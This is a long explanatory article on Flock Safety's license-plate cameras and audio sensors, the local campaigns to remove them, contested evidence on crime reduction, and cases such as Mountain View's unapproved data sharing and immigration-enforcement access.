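# Local opposition to Flock Safety's license-plate cameras and audio sensors in the United States

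## How the cameras work and how the opposition began

Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta, makes automated license plate readers (ALPRs), which are cameras with software that reads the plate of every passing vehicle and stores it with the time and place. Most of its business comes from police, but homeowner associations, schools and private companies use the cameras too. Customers lease the cameras from Flock, which maintains them, and can search a database of what the cameras record. Since early 2025, residents of many American towns have pressed their councils to remove the cameras, both in liberal college towns and in places that voted heavily for Donald Trump.

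Garrett Langley, Matt Feury and Paige Todd founded Flock Safety in 2017. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) traces the idea to a string of break-ins that hit Langley, then an electrical engineer in metro Atlanta. He began asking why the local police had so little evidence. The three built a prototype at his kitchen table in three weeks. Homeowner associations were the first customers and still made up more than 40% of the business four years later, before police contracts overtook them. Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion in early 2022 and $8.3 billion by April 2026. Its annual recurring revenue passed $500 million in the first half of 2026.

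Flock Safety became known for its plate readers, but it now also sells video cameras, drones, search software and audio sensors, which are pole-mounted microphones that detect gunshots. More than half of its new revenue comes from products other than plate readers. A town may lease several of these products. The Addison Police Department's *Flock Safety FAQs* list 65 plate readers and 20 video cameras for the Dallas suburb, with a grant program covering 80% of the cost.

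### One car through the system

Flock's plate readers sit on poles and use motion detection to photograph the backs of passing cars. Flock Safety (2025) describes its standard model, the Falcon, as solar-powered and "infrastructure-free," meaning that it sends its pictures over the cellular network. Towns can therefore avoid most of the trenching and wiring, which probably helps explain how fast the cameras spread.

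According to a Flock Safety privacy FAQ posted on the website of the city of Westfield, Indiana, the camera deletes its copy of each picture after uploading it, and the lasting copy is stored encrypted on Amazon's cloud servers. Software in the cloud then reads the plate and classifies the vehicle by make, body type and color. It also records the state that issued the plate, whether the plate is partly hidden or missing, and features such as damage or aftermarket alterations. Flock calls the resulting record a "vehicle fingerprint". The term overstates a little how distinctive the record is, since two undamaged gray sedans of the same model would produce much the same record.

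The software makes mistakes. *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works* (Lieberman, 2026), written for the company, says the software reads characters with over 96% accuracy and identifies the issuing state with over 97% accuracy. Lieberman does not specify whether the first figure refers to whole plates or single characters. If it refers to whole plates, up to four reads in every hundred could contain an error. Lighting, weather, speed, camera angle and the condition of the plate all affect accuracy.

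The system then compares each plate with hotlists, which are lists of plates that police want to find. The main one comes from the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), the FBI's database of stolen cars and wanted people, and Flock refreshes its copy at least every 24 hours. Flock Safety's *National LPR Network* page also lists the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and more than 19 state databases as sources. Customers can also create their own lists. Businesses and private communities cannot access the FBI's list, according to Flock Safety's *The Hotlist* (2023), but they can put plates on a custom list and get a message when a camera detects one. They can also sign an agreement with the local police department to opt in to the police network, so that their privately leased cameras also check for cars the police want.

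Custom lists cover much more than stolen cars. A Flock Safety sales sheet, included in the papers for a public meeting, shows sample messages about a suspended student entering a campus and about a known sex offender.

If the gray sedan is on a list, officers receive an alert that its plate has been scanned, with the location. According to a description of the service quoted by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the nearest officer hears of the match "typically within a few seconds". The officer then decides what to do. Lieberman calls an alert a lead that requires human review and corroboration, and writes that it should never be the sole basis for enforcement.

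Most cars don't match anything, but the system keeps their records anyway. For years the default retention period was 30 days. In August 2026 Flock began recommending seven days, though Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, pointed out to Gioino that the recommendation isn't binding and that each city's contract sets the actual limit. The Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general found one agreement under which Flock keeps the data for five years. Police can also keep individual records for a case after the rest have expired.

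Until the records are deleted, an officer can search them by full plate, partial plate, place and time, or description. The best-known example followed the shooting at Brown University on December 13, 2025. Investigators had no name or plate number, only a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates. Gioino reports that Providence police searched for that description across more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the car had passed them 14 times since December 1. Police got the plate number from the pictures, used it to find the rental company, and in less than a week had traced the suspect to a storage unit in New Hampshire. A seven-day retention period would have erased the records of any passes from the first days of the month. Langley defends the shorter period by saying that over 90% of searches without a full plate take place within a week.

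In a network search, an officer can search cameras that belong to other agencies, across a state or across the country. Each customer's sharing settings control which outside agencies may search its cameras, and a search log records who searched, when, and for what stated reason. Flock Safety maintains in *Customers Own and Control Their Flock Data* (2026) that sharing is off by default and that it gives no outsider access without the customer's permission. Many of the local disputes began when officials discovered that their settings allowed more outside access than they had thought.

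Residents often mistake Flock's plate readers for speed or red-light cameras, which catch drivers breaking traffic rules and usually lead to a ticket. A plate reader records every car that passes and adds it to a searchable history, whether or not the driver has done anything wrong. Flock's cameras do not measure speed, and the company does not offer them for issuing traffic citations.

### FreeForm

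Older plate readers are of little use when a witness remembers only a detail such as a ladder on the roof. In February 2025 Flock announced FreeForm, which lets an officer type a description in ordinary language and uses AI to search for matching images. Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* (2025) gives "blue SUV with a racing stripe" and "white F-150 with a ladder in the back" as examples. The company introduced other tools at the same time, including one that flags a plate seen on more than one vehicle in the past 30 days, since it may have been swapped.

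Flock's FreeForm search tool mostly saves police time. On the product page, Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm*, an operator from the Elk Grove police describes narrowing 6,000 hits to three cars with one click. But another sample search on the page, "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat", is for a person. Flock says that results about people come from video feeds, while the plate readers supply only vehicles. The company also stresses that FreeForm does not use facial recognition, so it finds people by their appearance and clothing without matching a face to a name.

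404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reviewed search data and found that police had made at least hundreds of searches for people, including one for a "person on skateboard" and some that mentioned a target's race or signs of political affiliation. Flock denies that users can search by race, ethnicity, religion or nationality. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* objects that an officer can still search for a person of a certain skin color with certain hair, tattoos and clothes, which is nearly the same as searching by race. Flock's assurance to councils that its plate readers photograph cars and do not identify people is accurate for those devices, but a town like Addison, which also leases video cameras, has a system that can do more.

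### What the numbers count

The published figures on Flock's size disagree, mostly because they count different things.

The customer numbers come from Flock. In July 2026 it claimed more than 6,000 communities, 5,000 law enforcement agencies and 1,000 businesses. Its page on the national network lists lower figures, over 5,000 communities and 4,800 connected agencies in 49 states, and journalists have quoted both sets. Flock does not define "community", but it counts neighborhoods as communities, so the total is not a count of cities. An agency may be a city police department, a sheriff's office or a campus force.

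The two main camera counts come from Flock and from DeFlock, an opposition group that publicly maps plate readers reported by volunteers. In August 2026, Flock told reporters for Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* that its count was over 120,000. DeFlock's map showed more than 130,000 by that month, according to Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, but it includes plate readers of every make, such as those of Flock's competitors Motorola Solutions and Axon.

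DeFlock's map is probably incomplete, because the two figures together imply that all other manufacturers have only about 10,000 cameras on American roads, which seems too few. The map held 76,000 plate readers in February, and much of the increase of more than 50,000 in six months must come from new volunteers as well as new cameras. DeFlock's figure is therefore safer to treat as a minimum. The ACLU's estimate for Flock alone, which Common Dreams reported in the summer, was lower, at 80,000 to 100,000 devices. A higher count connected with Dunwoody, Georgia, is in dispute.

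The largest number, more than 20 billion plate reads a month, also comes from the company. It counts every scan, so a commuter who passes three cameras on the way to work and the same three on the way home adds 120 scans in twenty working days. The United States has somewhat under 300 million registered vehicles, so the average is around 70 scans per vehicle per month. The number varies widely between vehicles, and a car in a town without cameras may produce none.

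### From the first cameras to December 2026

Opponents complain that the cameras record everyone's movements, whether or not they are suspected of a crime, in a database that police can search without a warrant. They also say that individual officers and immigration authorities have already used it for purposes no council approved. Flock answers that each camera takes a single picture of the back of a car on a public road, that customers own the data and decide who may see it, and that police use the leads to solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved.

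For most of the company's history, few people heard either argument. By 2024 Flock had cameras in more than 4,000 cities, and councils generally approved them as routine police equipment. Will Freeman, an activist in Colorado, started DeFlock that October. Three months later, Flock sent the project a cease-and-desist letter.

The disputes of 2025 were mainly about who was searching the camera data. In May a sheriff's deputy in Johnson County, Texas, ran a nationwide search for a woman suspected of having had an abortion. In August Flock admitted to a Denver television station that it had run a pilot program with U.S. Customs and Border Protection, the parent agency of Border Patrol, although Langley had earlier denied having federal contracts. He later conceded that "we clearly communicated poorly", and Flock ended the pilot. In October the University of Washington Center for Human Rights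 (UWCHR, 2025) reported that at least eight of the 31 Washington state police agencies whose records it examined appeared to have given Border Patrol direct access to their cameras that year.

Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) describes the opposition in Flagstaff, Arizona, which had 36 of the cameras. The police withdrew the city's data from the state and national networks, shared it with only two local agencies, and cut retention from 30 days to 14. Residents still filled the public comment period in December with objections, and the council voted to end the contract. Mayor Becky Daggett had hoped tighter rules would be enough but concluded that the community had lost trust in Flock.

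Langley made the company's position harder by calling DeFlock "terroristic" in an interview and then writing to customers that Flock and the police were under "coordinated attack" from activists who wanted to defund the police. Jim Williams, the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, replied that he saw local citizens asking questions, and called it "democracy in action". A few days later, Staunton published the exchange and announced that it was ending its contract.

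In February 2026, national news outlets began to treat these local disputes as one movement. Michigan Public reported that at least 30 localities had canceled contracts or switched off cameras since the start of 2025, many in the previous three months. BGR's *People Across The US Are Tearing Down Flock's Traffic Cameras* drew on a report that month by the writer Brian Merchant, who had found campaigns from San Diego to Virginia. The same month, Flock and Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, dropped a planned partnership after a Super Bowl advertisement for Ring's pet-finding feature caused a public backlash.

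Many cities and counties ended their Flock contracts or declined to renew them that summer. The terminations crossed party lines. In August the council of Lago Vista, Texas, which Trump had carried by 20 points, voted unanimously to leave. News that officers had tracked wives and former partners added to the pressure, and some people began destroying the cameras. Stateline's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026) reported that more than 50 communities had canceled their contracts or deactivated their cameras since January.

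On August 13 Langley announced the seven-day recommendation, along with tools to restrict sharing and detect abusive searches. He told Fortune (2026) that many optional safeguards would become mandatory by January 1, including software that locks out a user whose searches look abnormal until the department has reviewed them. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* noted that many of the changes would work only if customers enforced them. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* argued that local governments could still choose long retention periods, and that Flock was responsible for "building the door and handing out the keys". DeFlock rejected the whole package and went ahead with a week of protests and teaching sessions, for which its organizers said more than 25,000 people had registered.

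Flock insisted throughout that it was gaining far more customers than it lost. On December 2, after a round of cuts in October, it announced that it was laying off 28% of its staff (first reported in Primack, 2026, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*). In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026), the company called the past year "the most challenging we've faced" and attributed some of its troubles to the industry and some to itself.

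## San Marino, California: do the cameras reduce crime?

Flock tells councils that its cameras reduce crime, and one of its showcase examples was San Marino, a wealthy Los Angeles suburb of about 12,000 people. The company credited its cameras with an 80% fall in residential burglaries in early 2021 compared with the same period of 2020. In other sales material, it claimed a 70% fall in residential burglaries and a 19% fall in serious crime. Cyrus Farivar checked the claims for Forbes in 2024 and found that burglaries had risen slightly and serious crime had hardly changed.

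Farivar also questioned similar claims by Flock about Fort Worth, Texas; Dayton, Ohio; and Lexington, Kentucky. In Dayton, Flock had advertised a 46% reduction in violent crime after six months in an area with 29 cameras. Even if the San Marino and Dayton figures were accurate, they compare each place only with its own past, so they can't separate the cameras' effect from the effects of other changes over the same period.

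### Why before-and-after figures mislead

A lot changed between early 2020 and early 2021. For example, the pandemic kept many people at home, and burglars generally prefer empty houses.

Small numbers also make before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Imagine a thousand towns that each average six burglaries a quarter, with nothing changing from year to year. About five of them would still go from ten or more burglaries in one quarter to two or fewer in the same quarter a year later by chance, a fall of at least 80%. A company with many customers can feature those towns in its marketing. Towns also tend to buy cameras after a period of unusually high crime, when crime would probably have fallen anyway.

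The usual remedy is to compare the town with similar places that have no cameras. In an invented example, car thefts fall from 100 to 80 in a town that installs cameras, and from 100 to 85 over the same period in a similar town without them. The first town would probably have reached about 85 without cameras, so the estimated effect is 5 fewer thefts, not 20. This comparison works only if thefts were following the same trend in both towns before the first town installed cameras.

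Even this comparison can mislead if the cameras displace crime from the first town to the second. If five thefts move, the first town has five fewer and the second has five more. The cameras then appear to have prevented ten thefts, although they prevented none.

San Francisco shows why local drops in crime should be compared with statewide trends. In NPR's *San Francisco's car crime has plunged. How much credit does Flock deserve?* (2026), Greg Rosalsky calculated that car thefts in the city fell almost 59% and car break-ins more than 82% between the first eight months of 2022 and the same months of 2026. The police called plate readers "instrumental". But *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026), by the local advocacy group GrowSF, cites state data showing that thefts from vehicles fell 78% in San Francisco and 37% across California from 2022 to 2025. The city did much better than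 the state, but the statewide decline accounts for a good part of the city's.

The cameras may have helped to keep break-ins falling, but they cannot have started the decline. GrowSF found that the sharp drop began in September 2023, when the city launched an operation against organized crews and the people who bought their stolen goods. The police installed their first Flock cameras in March 2024.

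### The car-theft study

In August 2026 Anderson reported for NPR that a preliminary study suggested Flock cameras could deter car theft. The study is the best evidence so far in the company's favor. Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, released it as a working paper that summer and explained it in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank.

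Mourtgos and Adams studied 216 police agencies that switched on their first Flock cameras between 2017 and 2023. They used each agency's activation month and the crime figures it reported to the FBI to compare its crime trend with that of agencies without the cameras. Their full sample had 3,108 agencies without cameras, but in City Journal they put the comparison group at 1,800, probably because they counted only agencies with similar populations. According to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026), the company supplied the installation data but did not pay for the study or influence its design.

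In the year after the cameras went live, car thefts fell about 11% relative to the comparison agencies. The share of car thefts that police cleared by arrest rose 15.9%. Few car thefts are cleared this way. Police nationally cleared 8.2% in 2023, and a 15.9% rise would take that to about 9.5%, or 13 more solved thefts per thousand. Stolen cars that were eventually found typically came back about 6.7 hours sooner, but the cameras did not measurably speed up the return of stolen cars overall.

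The most detailed criticism comes from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that is suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its Flock cameras. *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft*, by its researcher West (2026), points out that only 168 of the 216 agencies had data from both before and after the cameras arrived. More seriously, the agencies that bought cameras were already seeing car thefts fall, relative to the others, in the four months before activation, so some of the 11% drop may just be the continuation of an earlier decline.

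Arrests had also begun to rise three months early. Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge this and list several possible reasons, including pilot cameras, wrongly recorded dates and a broader campaign against car theft. The effect could be real but mistimed if the reason was pilot cameras or wrong dates, whereas a campaign would mean that ordinary police work explains some of the increase. Their data don't show which explanation is correct.

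The 11% figure also depends on how the agencies are weighted. Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026) reports West's analysis, in which the effect appears when agencies with more car theft count for more. When every agency counts equally or is weighted by population, the number of thefts shows no statistically significant change.

Suppose, for example, that car thefts in one city fall from 1,000 to 880, while nine towns with 10 thefts each see no change. Total thefts fall 11%, but the average decline across the ten places is only 1.2%. Flock interprets this kind of difference as a sign that the cameras help most where the problem is worst. That may be right, but theft is also most likely to fall back toward normal on its own in places where it was unusually high.

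Mourtgos and Adams also measured car theft as a ratio to other property crime, which removes the effect of anything that raises or lowers all property crime together. On this measure the decline was 5.2%, and the two groups of agencies had followed fairly similar trends before the cameras arrived. Even West accepts that one could view this as credible evidence of an effect. But a police campaign against car thieves would also lower the ratio, and so could local differences in the wave of Kia and Hyundai thefts that spread through social media during those years.

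A reduction of around 5% in car theft is therefore a more defensible estimate than 11%, and even that could be too high. The San Marino claim also lacks support, because Mourtgos and Adams found no comparable fall in other property crime, which includes burglary. They did not examine violent crime.

### Earlier experiments

The strongest earlier studies are two randomized experiments that used plate readers mounted on patrol cars. Randomization addresses the main weakness of the car-theft study because chance, rather than the police, decides which places get the readers.

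In Northern Virginia in 2010, Cynthia Lum and colleagues picked 30 small areas with a lot of car theft and randomly chose 15 for patrols with plate readers. Four officers patrolled those areas in half-hour visits, while the other 15 got normal policing. The researchers found no significant difference in car theft or overall crime over the following 30 days.

*Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (Taylor, Koper and Woods, 2012) describes an experiment on 117 stretches of road in Mesa where thieves often drove stolen cars. The experiment randomly assigned 45 stretches to a specialist car-theft unit with plate readers, 45 to the same unit checking plates by hand, and 27 to ordinary patrols. The readers led to more recovered cars and more arrests, but thefts did not fall.

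CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalog of crime programs, rates plate readers "Ineffective" based on these two experiments. Opponents could easily overstate what this rating shows. The experiments, conducted in 2008–2010, tested plate readers on a few patrol cars for short periods, and neither was large enough to detect a 5% reduction in crime reliably. Flock's fixed cameras watch the same road day and night, so the results do not apply directly to them.

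Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* reviews several other studies, whose results tend to weaken under closer analysis. In 2013, Koper, Taylor and Woods found that drug crime fell after patrols with plate readers but rose on the routes where officers checked plates by hand, which suggests that some of it moved. In Buffalo, New York, a 2017 study found less violent crime around roadblocks with plate readers in a simple before-and-after count, but an increase once the researchers adjusted for the seasons.

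Atlantic City, New Jersey, had the most encouraging result before 2026. In 2025, John Shjarback and James Sarkos found that shootings, car theft and property crime all fell after the city expanded its camera network. But the city had started a separate crime-fighting program in the same month, which makes it hard to tell how much the cameras contributed.

### Solving cases

Cameras can help police solve crimes even if they deter no one. Deterrence depends on potential offenders expecting to be caught, and the economist Jillian Carr notes in *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers* that they must first notice the added risk. Solving a case requires only that the right car passed a camera. An arrest comes too late to prevent that crime, but it may prevent later ones by taking a repeat offender off the street.

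Researchers usually measure how well police solve crimes by the clearance rate, the share of reported cases that police close by arrest or, less often, for another reason, such as the suspect's death. Flock claimed in 2024 that one additional plate reader per sworn officer was associated with a 9.1% higher clearance rate. This is a correlation across agencies, and Mourtgos and Adams object that such comparisons reflect which cities have crime problems as much as what the cameras do. Flock Safety (2025) credited its technology with an 11% rise in Oakland's clearance rate for violent crime after the cameras were deployed, but this figure only compares the rate before and after deployment.

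The most relevant study of whether plate readers help police solve crimes comes from Charlotte, North Carolina. In *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, Koper and Lum (2019) followed cases of car theft, theft of vehicle parts and robbery after the city installed nearly 100 fixed readers. According to the Reason Foundation's review, police solved more car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras. The improvement was no longer statistically significant once Koper and Lum accounted for differences between the cases.

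Atlanta, where Flock is based, should be a favorable place to look for an effect. Matt Scott's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (Atlanta Community Press Collective, 2026) compares the city's clearance rates in FBI data for 2021 and 2025. The rates for robbery, aggravated assault, burglary and car theft changed by no more than one percentage point. The homicide clearance rate fell from 53.4% to 48.0%, after peaking at 61.9% in 2023, and the rate for theft from vehicles doubled, but only from 1.4% to 2.8%.

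Scott's comparison has the same flaw as Flock's San Marino claim, since nobody knows what Atlanta's rates would have been without the cameras. The camera total in his title covers cameras linked through Axon's software, not Flock's, so it is a poor measure of how many plate readers the city added. The homicide figures are also in dispute. Atlanta's police chief announced a clearance rate of 77.55% for 2025, and the department did not explain the gap when Scott asked. The Atlanta data do rule out a large, obvious jump in solved crimes.

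This is compatible with the cameras helping to solve many individual cases. In February 2026 Langley wrote that one Atlanta detective had solved 35 homicides in a year using Flock. The police may well have used the cameras in all 35, but they would have solved some of them by other means, as they solved homicides before the cameras existed. The search for the Brown University gunman is a better example of the cameras helping, because investigators had no plate number until they got one from the cameras.

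### One million investigations and 10,000 missing people

Flock's two best-known totals, about 1 million investigations aided and 10,000 missing people found in 2025, come from a survey of its own customers, described in *How Effective Is Flock?* (Flock Safety, 2026). Nearly 700 police agencies replied, about one in seven of those that use Flock. Agencies that kept records of cases involving Flock reported counts, and the rest estimated percentages.

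For solved crimes, Flock used estimates from 307 agencies, gave more weight to agencies that solve more cases, and concluded that its technology had assisted in about 20% of cleared cases. To reach 1 million, it started from national FBI crime figures, assumed that its customers' areas accounted for at least 40% of crime, and applied the 20%. It then added investigations in which police had only searched the system or received a lead, help to neighboring departments, and drone flights. The total is therefore not a count of solved crimes. Flock calls the figures "directional estimates rather than audited totals".

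The missing-person figure involves less guesswork but has similar problems. Flock calculated how many people the responding agencies had found per resident and applied that rate to all its customers, which gave about 9,900. Using separate rates for small, medium and large cities gave 11,900. The company repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different random selections of the agencies and got a range of 8,000 to 19,600. The range does not account for any departments that overestimated Flock's role, or for the possibility that satisfied customers were more likely to respond. Flock checked that the respondents resembled its other customers in population, but this does not address either problem.

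In *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*, the city of Raleigh, North Carolina, credits Flock with helping to locate seven missing people between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. Raleigh has about half a million residents, so the same rate across the United States would produce about 3,000 a year. One city is limited evidence, and Raleigh may have few cameras for its size, since it spends only about $75,000 a year on them. Still, to reach the national figure of 10,000 a year, other places would have to average more than three times Raleigh's rate.

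Raleigh also reports 154 recovered vehicles and 244 cleared cases, which comes to less than $500 in camera fees per case. That looks like good value if the cameras made the difference in most of them, but a camera can have "assisted" in a case that police would have cleared without it. In Flock's survey, 42% of the agencies that answered the question said the company's technology had been involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area, while Mourtgos and Adams found no overall improvement in recovery. Both can be true, because owners and patrol officers find many stolen cars without a camera, and an alert may lead police to a car that would have been found anyway. These totals also don't account for the time that wrong alerts waste or the harm they cause.

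Flock had made a similar claim before. Its *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024) put the number of crimes solved at over 700,000 a year. Flock employees did the study, and two academics oversaw it. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, told Koebler for *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* (2024) that he "would have done things much differently". He had since changed the direction of his own research on Flock because he found police records too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistics.

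### The police case and Austin

Police leaders mostly cite individual cases to support the cameras. Jeff Potts, who heads the Minnesota Chiefs of Police Association, told Anderson there was "no question" that plate readers could be very helpful. The Tompkins County Sheriff's Office in New York says they identify suspects' vehicles quickly, help agencies work together and act as a visual deterrent to major crime. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, says officers can follow a car with cameras and drones instead of starting a dangerous chase.

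The deterrence claim has the weakest support of these. The claim about speed is much more believable, but studies of annual crime totals would largely miss faster arrests. A robbery counts as one crime and one clearance whether police catch the robber in two days or two weeks.

Austin, Texas, ended its Flock contract in June 2025. The following May, after a shooting spree across the city, Mayor Kirk Watson, a Democrat, said the technology could have helped police track down the three suspects more quickly, Axios reported. A faster arrest during a spree can prevent further shootings, so the possible benefit was large. But the cameras could have helped only if police had a plate number or a usable description of a car early on, and if that car had passed a camera.

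## Mountain View, California: outside agencies searched the city's cameras

Mike Canfield, the police chief of Mountain View, a Silicon Valley city of about 80,000 people, believed Flock's cameras helped his officers solve crimes. He turned off all 30 of them on February 2, 2026, after his department discovered that hundreds of outside agencies had been searching them without its approval.

The city council had approved the cameras as a pilot program in May 2024, and the police promised residents strict limits on who could use them. Outside agencies were supposed to get the department's permission first and agree to the city's rules, which ban searches for immigration enforcement. About 75 California agencies had permission by January 2026.

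In July 2025 the Mountain View Voice, a local newspaper, requested the search logs. According to the newspaper's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026), the request helped prompt the department to begin a deeper review of its system. The department's earlier audits had mostly covered its own officers' searches.

### What the police found

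The review found two sharing settings the department had not known about. From August to November 2024, one let agencies across the country search what was then the city's only camera. The other let agencies across California search the city's cameras from August 2024 until the police turned the setting off on January 5, 2026.

According to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), the statewide setting affected 29 of the city's 30 cameras, while the Voice wrote that it affected all 30. The counts probably differ because the last camera went up on January 16, after the police had turned the setting off.

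The city also named the federal agencies that had searched the first camera. They were offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) in Kentucky and Nashville, Air Force bases in Virginia and Ohio, the inspector general of the General Services Administration, and the Lake Mead National Recreation Area. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was not among them. Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) helps explain how these agencies joined the network. It lists pilot projects with ATF's Louisville and Nashville offices that ran throughout those months, and counts military bases and national parks among the company's established federal customers.

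The city says these agencies "accessed" its data, but nobody knows whether they saw any of it. Flock's logs record what an agency searched for but not what it found, and the company had no other records from 2024 that could show whether the agencies saw the city's data.

The statewide setting exposed far more data. The Voice analyzed the logs and counted roughly 600,000 searches by more than 250 unapproved California agencies between December 2024 and December 2025. The city's January statement gives no totals. The police had blacked out the reasons for the searches before releasing the logs. Canfield said nothing had "jumped off the page" in an initial review.

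It also remains unclear who turned the settings on. The city's statement blamed Flock for the nationwide one. Flock replied that settings "are always under the control of the agency", according to Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026). Three weeks later, the police department gave the council a more cautious report. Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police recommend terminating license plate camera contract* (2026) says that, according to the report, an administrator could turn either setting on or off with a single click, and Flock couldn't say how the settings were enabled because it didn't log such changes in 2024. An employee of the department could therefore have done it by mistake, but the report says Flock never mentioned either feature during setup or training.

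The department deserves some of the blame in any case. It had checked outside searches at "random intervals" and noticed nothing wrong, but comparing the agencies in the log with the 75 on its list would have revealed the problem.

In *Message to the Community from Police Chief Mike Canfield*, Canfield (2026) apologized to residents and wrote that his earlier assurances to them were "not grounded in the Flock system's actual practice". He still credited the cameras with helping to solve crimes. In his report to the council, he wrote that they had helped in 194 burglary cases and that police had used them to identify or arrest 41 suspects.

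Dozens of residents spoke against the cameras at the council meeting on February 24. One of them, George Duque, had fled Colombia with his mother and sister 35 years earlier. San José Spotlight (2026) quotes him as saying he couldn't imagine how he would have felt "knowing that ICE was coming after people like my family". The council voted unanimously to end the contract, for which the city had paid $154,650.

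### How one search reaches thousands of agencies

Each Flock customer's network consists of its cameras and the records they produce. An administrator at the police department chooses who else may search it. Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) explains the options.

At the most restrictive setting, only a police department's own officers can search its cameras. With one-to-one sharing, the department gives access to a particular agency, such as the police in the next town. It can also share with every agency within a certain distance, such as 10 miles. Mountain View believed it was using one-to-one sharing with its 75 approved agencies.

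Statewide lookup lets every participating agency in the state search the cameras, and national lookup does the same for participating agencies across the country. A national search requires a complete plate number, so an officer can't use one to look for a vehicle by color and type alone.

Departments join these pools because opening their cameras to national lookup lets them search the cameras of all the others that have joined. This matters when a suspect leaves town, and Flock cites kidnapped children and missing elderly people whom police found across jurisdictional lines. Data that Mountain View's police used with other cities' police helped them arrest a carjacking suspect in San Francisco and rescue a kidnapping victim in San Jose. By August 2025, 75% of Flock's police customers had enrolled in national lookup, according to a letter by Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon quoted in 404 Media's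 *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*.

A network search takes an officer no more effort than a local one because Flock keeps all its customers' records in a central database. The software searches the records of every network whose settings give the officer's agency access. The police in Renton, Washington, had a list of 91 organizations that shared cameras with them directly. But *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, found that some of the Renton police's searches covered as many as 6,511 networks.

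Each search then appears in the log of every network it covered, which is how a city of 80,000 people could have 600,000 outside searches in its log. A San Diego detective who ran a statewide search for a stolen truck would have added one to Mountain View's total without having any interest in the city. The total therefore does not mean that police looked up Mountain View drivers 600,000 times. It averages about six searches a day for each of the 250 agencies, which looks like routine police work.

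Any of those agencies could have found a Mountain View driver, and none of them had promised the city not to search for immigration purposes. The log also grew by about 1,500 outside searches a day, too many for anyone to review by hand.

### What California law forbids

Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explains in ABC7's *Mountain View suspends license plate readers* that a state law, Senate Bill 34, prohibits California police from giving plate data to federal agencies or agencies in other states. State law also forbids sharing it for immigration enforcement. Sharing between California agencies is legal.

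The nationwide setting therefore broke state law, as Canfield acknowledged. It affected only one camera, for about three months. The statewide setting affected far more cameras for far longer but broke only the city's own policy.

Data shared within California can still leave the state, because an approved agency can pass on what it finds. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing the city of El Cajon, near San Diego, for allegedly sharing plate data with more than 100 agencies in other states. El Cajon's police were on Mountain View's approved list and had run about 7,000 searches that included Mountain View's cameras in just over a year. Mountain View removed El Cajon from the list the day the Voice asked about it.

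Other California cities had similar problems. San José Spotlight reported that agencies across the country could search nearby Palo Alto's cameras from as early as July 2023, although the city's police said none of the out-of-state or federal searches had matched a record. Santa Cruz's police chief told his council in November 2025 that Flock had identified violations of state law "within their system architecture", as quoted in *Flock promises to implement logging feature it claimed existed* by Have I Been Flocked, a campaign website that collects and publishes Flock's search logs.

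The day after Canfield turned off his cameras, Flock Safety (2026) emailed its California police customers. It conceded that some California communities had shared data with agencies in other states, and that clearer instructions and stronger protections from Flock would have helped them follow the law. It said it had disabled national lookup for all California agencies in March 2025 and, in June, had blocked agencies elsewhere from setting up new sharing with them. Flock also claimed that customers could see their sharing settings and every instance of sharing "at all times". That was not true of Mountain View in 2024, when Flock kept no log of changes to the settings.

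### Immigration enforcement

Federal immigration officers have obtained Flock data both by asking local police to search for them and by searching directly.

The University of Washington researchers call the first method "side door" access. It became public in May 2025, when 404 Media found that local officers had entered "ICE" or "immigration" as the reason for their searches. The researchers found a clear case in Washington state that same month, when a user at the Yakima County sheriff's office ran two searches that covered 89 networks and gave "ICE" as the reason. They also cite a blog's report that federal agents emailed police mailing lists to ask for Flock searches and that officers from several departments obliged.

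Some of these requests came from Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of ICE that has traditionally investigated crimes such as human trafficking and child exploitation. A search marked "HSI assist" could be for a criminal investigation or for immigration enforcement, although HSI had reportedly moved most of its investigators to deportation work by 2025.

HSI had direct access through a Flock pilot project from March 3 to May 1, 2025, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had it through another from May 9 to August 24. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More Than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* reported that at least one police department hadn't known or understood that it was sharing data with CBP.

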